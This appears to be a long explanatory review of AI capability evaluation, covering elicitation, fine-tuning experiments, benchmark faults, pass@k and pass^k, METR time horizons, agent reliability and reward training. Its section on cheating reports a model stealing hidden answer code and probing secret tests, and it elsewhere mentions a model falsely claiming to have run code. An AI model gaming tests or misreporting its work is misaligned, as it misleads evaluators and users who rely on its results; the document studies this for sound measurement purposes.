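A more elaborate harness does not always raise a model's score. In an early experiment, METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming and web research. With a simple harness, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and OpenAI's post-training raised that to 30%. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but that gain could have been due to chance. Two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

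These numbers are for GPT-4, and METR expected that considerable room for improvement remained. But they suggest why the elicitation gap varies so much. The gap was wide before OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions and use tools, and much of it closed afterward.

### Where "five to twenty times" comes from

In its protocol, AISI states that elicitation can improve performance as much as "increasing training compute between five and twenty times". Blogs credit this figure to AISI, but it probably comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a review of older work.

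Davidson and colleagues defined a compute-equivalent gain, C′/C, to compare enhancements that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. C is the computation used to train a model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the enhancement. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so Toolformer's gain was more than 20.

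Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Both numbers are lower bounds, but people seem to have later treated them as the two ends of a range. Some individual estimates are much higher. Cleaner training data combined with majority voting had a gain above 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks. Training a model to follow instructions improved its ability to do so as much as using more than 3,900 times the computation would have, but had no gain on many other language tests.

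Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The models they covered date from 2023 or earlier, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length and use tools. The multiple they reported is best read as a description of those older models, since their review gives no reason to expect the same multiple from a current one.

### Fine-tuning and the few-parameter experiment

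Fine-tuning on the task is usually the most powerful method, but its results are the hardest to interpret. If a model succeeds after training on a thousand worked solutions, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had or created a new one.

One way to tell is to see how small a change to the model is enough to raise its score. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) compares pretrained models before and after full fine-tuning on a task, then measures how much of the gap can be closed by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. If s₀ is the score before fine-tuning, s₁ the score after full fine-tuning and sₙ the score after training n parameters, the share recovered is (sₙ − s₀)/(s₁ − s₀). For example, if training n parameters raises a model's score from 20% to 50%, and full fine-tuning would raise it to 80%, the share recovered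 is half.

Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered rose with the number of parameters along an S-shaped logistic curve. This pattern held across subjects, task formats, and model families and sizes. It also held for models trained to reason and for models given more computation at test time. The researchers picked the parameters at random, so these counts are upper limits, and a better choice might need fewer.

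A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about as much as 35 words of plain text. It is hard to see how a body of medical knowledge or a set of mathematical methods could fit into that, so the trained parameters must mostly be directing the model to knowledge and methods that its billions of other parameters already contain.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make this precise by measuring the information that a model takes in from its training examples. Before each example, they ask how many bits it would take to encode the right answer using the model's current predictions. An answer the model expects takes few bits, and a surprising one takes many. They add up these costs and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

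EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

Here ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode answer yᵢ to question xᵢ using θᵢ₋₁, the model's weights just before it trains on that example, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average number of bits per new example. Suppose four examples take 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the finished model averages 0.5 bits per new example. The excess description length is 5 − (4 × 0.5) = 3 bits. If an ability is latent, the bits per example should drop almost at once, while a model that has to learn the task from scratch will need extra bits for many more examples. In line with this, *Bits That Count* (2026) found in experiments that a few bits from a single example could often be enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

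If a small change to a model greatly improves its score, that is good but not conclusive evidence that the model already had the ability. One weakness is that the change may have taught the model only the answer format. Suppose a base model scores 0% on questions with four options because it never replies with a letter. Training a few parameters might teach it to reply with any letter, which would raise its score to 25% by luck. If full fine-tuning reaches 50%, the small change has closed half the gap without the model showing any knowledge of the subject. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning a format produces an early burst of improvement that is distinct from gaining an ability. A tester can guard against this by measuring the gap from the 25% expected from guessing instead of from 0%.

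Another weakness is that some new procedures are short. Thirty-five words are enough to explain how to break a long multiplication into small ones. If a model could already do the small multiplications and the additions but had never combined them, training that changed it only slightly might teach it to do so. The model already had most of what it needed, but it arguably couldn't do long multiplication before the training, unless some prompt or set of tools would have brought out that ability.

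Controls help because they show whether the same small change works on a model that lacks the ability. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments that come close to this. Fine-tuning on 29 worked examples of reasoning recovered substantial reasoning performance in a model with 32 billion parameters, but led to only small gains or losses in versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. So the examples alone were not enough to produce the skill, and the larger model must have contributed something that the smaller ones lacked, though that could have been a greater capacity to learn from few examples.

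Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, added controls to a related test, which looked for hidden tendencies rather than abilities. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it had not run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour, updating only part of a small set of added weights. When they updated 5% of these weights, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for the false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviours. The model learned nothing when they updated too few weights, and the difference between the behaviours disappeared when they updated all of them.

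Their results also weaken the opposite inference, that a model lacks an ability if a small change does not bring it out. Gemma3-27b-it learned to answer English questions in Greek only when they trained at least a quarter of the added weights. It could presumably write Greek if asked, so it lacked only the tendency to answer in Greek. The need for a large change can therefore reflect a weak tendency as well as a missing ability. Whether training by reward follows the same pattern is disputed.

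### Which failures a tester should repair

Testers cannot fix everything that goes wrong, or they would end up doing the task for the model. METR (2024) offers guidelines for deciding which failures to fix. It counts a failure as spurious if a small, general repair would remove it. Examples are software that cuts off the instructions, a model that refuses the task, and a model that submits its work unchecked with plenty of tokens left. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious repair. Some failures fall in between because the repair helps on one task but may hurt on another. For example, a model that checks every step may avoid mistakes on a short task but run out of tokens on a long one.

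METR asks testers to improve the prompts, tools and training on one set of tasks and then measure the result on another, so that they don't fit the set-up to the test. It also asks them to repair every spurious failure, even on the final test, but leave the real ones. METR describes its categories of spurious and real failures as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

The rule allows a tester to count a run that ends in a spurious failure as a success. In the earlier example of a model that answered 20 multiplications correctly and suggested a calculator for the other 180, METR would probably class the 180 replies as spurious, and the tester could then record 200 successes. That is a cautious choice if the aim is to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability, but it doesn't measure how well the model multiplies, because it assumes the model would have answered all 180 correctly.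 Fixing the fault and running those questions again would show whether it can.

### When the test rejects correct work

Some scores are low because the test is faulty, and better elicitation cannot correct them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which automatic tests decide whether a model's solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

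OpenAI found that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as described. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow. They required a particular way of writing the solution and rejected others that worked. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that weren't in the problem description.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI selected, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, so faulty problems were bound to be more common among them. Still, the 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the full 500. If the tests rejected every fair solution to those 82, a flawless programmer would score less than 84%. A higher score would need some explanation other than skill, such as the model having seen the expected solutions in training. So near the top of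 the scale, a higher score on this benchmark might not mean a better programmer.

### Why the search has no end

A success proves that the system can succeed under the conditions tested, but a failure rules out only those conditions, and there are far too many possible conditions to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and testers can also vary the tools, the harness and the fine-tuning examples.

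Trying a random sample of prompts rules out less than one might hope. Suppose a tester draws 100 prompts at random from a large collection and all of them fail. Even if 3% of the prompts in the collection worked, this would happen about one time in twenty. Someone who tried 1,000 prompts from that collection could expect about 30 successes. A skilled user might do better by keeping whatever works and building on it, rather than choosing prompts at random.

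Fine-tuning makes the search more thorough, but its result still depends on the examples and the training method. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026) reports that it is hard to predict from older models' results which tasks will become solvable with a new model, and concludes that testers will have to keep raising their budgets.

A developer can sometimes set a useful upper limit on what users could get a model to do by giving testers better methods than the likely users will have. This works best when the users and their resources are known and do not change much. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that once the weights are public, the testers would have to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, including people who will invent better methods later. Redwood recommends forecasting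 such improvements and testing again as they arrive. METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and suggests that a second team then try to improve it.

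## How far is doing a task once from doing it dependably?

Anyone who relies on an AI system needs to know how often it will succeed at a task, as well as whether it can succeed at all. Evaluators have two measures for this, with names that are easy to confuse. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, then

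pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 5% of its attempts. The chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so the model has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. But the chance that two attempts both succeed is 0.25%.

Success rates multiply in the same way when a task has many steps. If a job has ten steps, the model gets each step right 90% of the time, and any failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. To finish the job 90% of the time, the model would need a success rate of about 99% on every step.

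### When tasks differ or failures go together

These formulas apply to a single task. A benchmark averages over many tasks, and very different models can have the same average. A model with a 5% chance of solving each task on any attempt will solve about 96% of them at least once in 64 attempts. A model that always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others will still solve only 5%. A tester therefore has to estimate pass@k or pass^k for each task separately and then average the results.

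*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k and gave formulas for estimating both pass^k and pass@k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs at a task succeed, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). For example, suppose 6 of 10 runs succeed. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 15 contain two successes and 6 contain two failures, so the estimates are about 33% for pass^2 and 87% for pass@2. Squaring the observed 60% success rate would give 36% for pass^2, but that method gives estimates that are too high on average.

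The simple formulas also give wrong results when failures share a cause. Suppose that in one run in ten of the ten-step job, the model misreads the instructions and fails every step, while the other nine runs go perfectly. Each step still succeeds 90% of the time, but now the whole job also succeeds 90% of the time. The model may also notice a failed step and repeat it. If it notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, with the same 90% chance of success, it finishes the job about 90% of the time. If it notices only half of its failures, it finishes about 57% of the time.

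### When many attempts are a fair test

A high pass@k is useful to someone who can easily make many attempts and has a reliable way to pick a good one. Yao and colleagues give the example of writing code, where automatic tests can show which programs work. They proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct result and an action such as a refund can't be repeated to choose the best attempt.

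The checker has to be very accurate if successes are rare. Suppose the model with the 5% success rate works with a checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the checker will accept about 50 right answers and 48 wrong ones. A user who takes the first accepted answer will get a wrong one almost half the time, even though pass@64 is 96%. Without a checker, a user who takes the first answer will get a right one only 5% of the time.

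### The 50% and 80% time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. The researchers timed human experts on mostly software tasks and ran models on the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times per task in early versions and now runs it six times.

For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

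P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and a is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from psychological testing again, with ln h as the model's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty. At P = 0.8, the equation becomes a(ln h − ln t) = ln 4, so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/a) times the 80% horizon. That makes it twice as long when the slope is 2 and four times as long when the slope is 1.

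On the original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The ratio between them is 10.7, which implies a slope of about 0.585. Extending the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 7 seconds, but that figure is not reliable, and METR does not publish 99% horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

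The table gives horizons for several models. The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as reported on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The figures for the newer set of tasks come from METR's data file, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduced in October 2026.

| Model | Set of tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
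| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Newer | 4.9 h | 49 min | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Newer | 5.9 h | 66 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Newer | 12.0 h | 70 min | 10.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon, so there would be little difference between them for work that has to succeed most of the time. The estimates are rough, though. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours at the 50% level and from 27 to 170 minutes at the 80% level.

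The 80% horizon also seems to depend more on the method than the 50% horizon does. METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, and corrected an error in its curve fitting in March. Between the old and new sets of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon rose from 27 to 49 minutes, while its 50% horizon hardly changed. A few failures on very short tasks can also lower the 80% horizon, because they flatten the whole curve.

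Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the shape of the curve. He refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If success hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in a model's success rate can also move its 80% horizon a long way within that range.

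A model's 50% horizon can average over tasks it reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails. In METR's tests on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With many attempts per task, pass@k in this range would approach two thirds and pass^k would approach one third. However, "always" here means in every one of only a handful of runs. A model with a true success rate of 90% on a task would succeed in all six of six runs more than half the time.

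### When a model cheats on the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

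| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating follows the logic of Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, since a model that steals the answer isn't attempting the task. But it also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is the problem of discarded outputs. For a customer who wants the work done as specified, the relevant figure is 11.3 hours, since a stolen answer is no use to them. Even that figure could change with the wording of the instructions, which METR thinks can affect how often models cheat.

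### From test tasks to real work

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

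Success on real work also depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI reported in November that its agents (models that act through tools over many steps) completed unaided 46% of its research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives the rates by type of work, which ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. That range is far wider than the gap between the shorter and longer tasks, so a time horizon in hours poorly predicts whether an agent can do a particular job. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved.

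In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models do on real research work, especially at the 80% level. Hong (2026) similarly reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models attempted real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results don't contradict METR's, because METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work.

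### How consistent agents are

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench to test agents on customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while it looks up and changes records. At the end, the software checks whether the database is in the one correct state. On the 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task (pass^8) was about 25%.

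With a 61% chance of success on every task, GPT-4o would have had a pass^8 of 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The actual figure was much higher, which means that it did some tasks dependably and others rarely. Some of the inconsistency came from the simulated customer, whose wording also varied from run to run.

GPT-4o is an old model, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used τ-bench and GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. The researchers ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, introduced faults into the tools and changed the format of the data. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

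Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many still did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. The agents' stated confidence came to match their actual success rates more closely. On GAIA, though, they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse at it.

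Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. For a task with success rate p̂ over the five runs, they calculate (2p̂ − 1)² and average the results over tasks. An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the same as an agent that passes all five, while one that passes three scores 0.04. So when a better model usually passes a task that earlier models always failed, the consistency score for that task falls. This could also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Pass^k avoids this problem because it rises whenever a task becomes more likely to succeed. The formula accounts for only a ninth of the overall reliability score, though, so it cannot explain the whole gap.

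The study has other limits. It used only one harness per benchmark. It also used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Rabanser and colleagues also chose how to combine their measures, and other combinations could give a different trend.

Some developers now report how often a model succeeds on every one of several attempts. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it gets each question either always right or always wrong, to 91%, if all the questions are equally hard for it.

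### The 32-step network test

AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven unfinished ones must have averaged about 18. The Decoder reported that a later version of the model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

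The three completed runs show that the model can do the whole sequence under these conditions, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it will. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so luck may account for some of the later version's improvement from three to six. However, the later version also completed a second simulation that the earlier one had failed to complete.

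Whether a 30% success rate is high or low depends on what happens after a failed attempt. A model that can make ten independent attempts without penalty has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI points out that its simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to succeed, in which case pass@10 would overstate the danger.

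### Missing skill, missing ability or noise

Researchers disagree about why a model does a task correctly only some of the time. Its failures might be random noise that more computation would remove, training might not yet have taught it to be dependable, or it might lack the ability and sometimes get lucky.

Some of the variation between runs is certainly noise. Rabanser and colleagues turned random sampling off wherever the model allowed it, and results still varied. Small rounding differences, which depend on how busy the servers are, can change a token and everything after it. Running the model many times and taking its most common answer can remove this kind of variation, provided the most common answer is the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise. The most common answer among 101 attempts will then be right about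 98% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the most common answer will be wrong about 98% of the time.

Noise can't explain why GPT-5 failed some tasks on every run. More identical attempts would probably not have helped much, though a larger token budget or a better harness might have. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still completing more steps of the network test as its budget approached 100 million tokens. If a model fails a task at every budget and with every harness, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability, provided that the task itself isn't faulty.

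The idea of a missing skill best fits tasks that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The model can already do them, and training may make it do them regularly, as reward training did for the small multiplication models that had been right only occasionally. (Whether such training also adds abilities is a separate dispute.) *CAST* (2026) takes this approach with agents, training them on critiques to make them more reliable over long tasks and scoring them by pass^k. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have deliberately trained for accurate confidence and fewer rule violations, the two areas where recent models improved most, but the companies keep their training methods secret.

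The line between skill and ability is least clear when a model has to notice its own mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools. In the ten-step job, noticing every mistake raised the success rate from 35% to 90% without making the model any better at a first attempt. Extra computation helps with such repairs only if something shows which step went wrong, as a failed test does in software. Agents had improved least on GAIA, where they had to judge for themselves which steps had gone wrong.

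Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model able enough to be always right would need no separate measure of reliability, but no current agent comes close to that on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same 90% success rate can be very different to work with. If one always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, its users can learn to do those tasks themselves, but if the other fails on a different tenth each time, somebody has to check everything it does.

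## Does training after pretraining create abilities or bring out existing ones?

The small multiplication models had already trained on some worked solutions, so training by reward only had to make a rare behaviour common. With large models it is harder to tell whether post-training has brought out an existing ability or created a new one. The answer matters because testers can predict most of what a model will be able to do by sampling it many times before post-training, but only if post-training brings out existing abilities rather than creating new ones.

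### How training by reward works

Most of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations with a known solution or programming tasks with tests. In its most common form, training on one problem has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight, with random sampling so that they differ.
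2. The program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.
3. The training software compares each reward r with the rest of the group by calculating an "advantage", (r − r̄)/σ, where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

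If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The rewards then do not change the weights, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The same is true if all eight are right. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem, a group of G answers includes both a success and a failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. With groups of eight, that is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 8% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts, and less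 than 0.1% for one it solves once in ten thousand.

So a model learns nothing directly from a problem that is far too hard for it. But practice on easier problems can change its odds of solving a harder one, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Much of the dispute is about how far this indirect effect extends.

### The case for bringing out

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, the starting model was a base model, while for programming and images it had already had some post-training. Each model tried each problem up to hundreds of times, and the researchers calculated pass@k.

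The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the starting models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. After training, models solved more problems nearly every time, but there were also more problems that they never solved.

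On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a model trained with RLVR solved almost no problems that its starting model had never solved. One would expect it to solve such problems if RLVR had taught it new ways of reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that today's RLVR models still reason within the limits of the models they started from.

Yue and colleagues tested several objections to their finding. One was that the starting models might have reached right answers by luck, through faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the working on the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the starting model had solved 25 problems on fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning throughout. On AIME 2024, the same was true of 5 out of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case. Another objection was that the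 trained models might do worse over many attempts only because their answers vary less. When the researchers raised the randomness of a trained model's sampling until its answers varied as much as the starting model's, it improved slightly but still did worse than the starting model.

Pass@k might also fail to detect a new ability even if training created one. The paper's results with distillation (fine-tuning a model on solutions written by a stronger one) suggest that it can detect one. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model clearly beat its starting model at every number of attempts. This is probably the paper's most useful comparison, because it makes RLVR's failure to do the same more informative.

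Yue and colleagues also argue that the starting model could have written the trained model's solutions. They found that the starting model assigned those solutions about the same probability as the more likely part of its own output. The evidence is suggestive but thin, since it comes from 16 solutions to each of two problems.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 problems in GSM8K that a small mathematics model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards, when it always chose the most likely token. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the starting model, it solved all 29 at least once. The table compares the starting model's results with what the pass@k formula would predict if it had the same 23.5% chance of solving each problem.

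| Attempts per problem | Observed pass@k | Predicted with the same chance on every problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The observed figures rise more slowly than the predicted ones because some problems were harder than others. At 32 attempts, the shortfall is about one problem out of the 29. "Brought out" is almost too strong a phrase for the easier problems, because random sampling alone often produced the right answer.

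Du and colleagues also examined a second small model during training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. Only about ten features changed much, mostly near the output. The features that grew stronger were related to layout, such as arithmetic signs, line breaks and the start of a new step. When the researchers strengthened the same features in the starting model, without training it further, the share of answers that were both right and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored format in scoring the answers.

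Much of the gain from a short period of reward training therefore came from the model giving answers in a form the checker could parse. This fits the few-parameter experiment, in which very small changes to a model's weights recovered much of the gain from full fine-tuning.

In the same study, Du and colleagues trained the second model for 2,000 more steps, and its accuracy with the format ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Learning the format can't explain that gain, which the researchers call a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning. But it may not be a new ability, because accuracy on single answers would also rise if the model had become more reliable on problems it used to solve one time in fifty.

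### The case for creating

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually beat the starting model. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that it can, and that it enables models to solve problems that were previously out of reach. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that can already perform two operations separately can learn through reward training to perform one on the result of the other. Studies of this kind use artificial tasks so that the researchers know which operations a model has practised. These studies have reported large gains in pass@k, where Yue and colleagues found losses.

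Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how training a model on individual steps could help it solve problems that combine them. Suppose a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If training on the individual steps, but not on the whole problem, raises its success on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the time.

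To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four symbol systems with their own rules, so that models could not have memorized the answers. In one of them, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and each expression is a movement forwards or backwards. "FWD (ad)" means 3 forwards and "BACK (ef)" means 33 backwards, so together they make 30 backwards, or "BACK (ec)". The researchers trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families only on single operations, with 3,200 examples from each system, then tested them on 800 chains of two to five operations.

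They singled out chains that a starting model had failed on all 128 attempts. After training, the model succeeded at least 12.5% of the time on 22.6% of these chains, and its average success rate on that group was about 60%. Success rates on whole chains also correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. This is good evidence that practice on simple problems can carry over to problems where a model's own attempts would have earned no reward.

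The gain may not be evidence of a new ability, because a model can fail 128 times on a problem it can sometimes solve. A model with a true success rate of 0.24% has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024. So if Wang and colleagues had drawn eight times as many answers, they might have found that many of the chains they count as newly solvable were solvable from the start. Some of the gain may also come from learning the answer format. The models' rewards on single operations began near zero, and only an exact answer in the required box counted. A model that seldom used the box could have failed all 128 times even if it calculated correctly.

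Cai and colleagues took a more direct approach to problems that a model always fails. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find which problems were just within or just beyond the model's reach. A stronger "teacher" model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these borderline problems. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the solutions, then ran ordinary RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. They carried out the whole process three times.

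The comparison with ordinary RLVR covered five models and three sets of mathematics problems. On average, ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After training with the new method, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 others that the starting models had solved.

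The teacher's worked solutions complicate the conclusion because they brought in outside information, as distillation does. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation extends what a model can solve. It is striking that only a few dozen of the teacher's solutions could have such an effect. But the paper includes no comparison with a model that received only those solutions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rewards.

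The averages also hide large differences between models. Ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B, more than Yue and colleagues' results would suggest, but lowered it by about 15 points for a Llama model. Some of the starting scores also look suspiciously low. One model, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length, solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. If something in the set-up limited its performance, such as a cap on answer length, then some of the problems it later solved were already within its ability.

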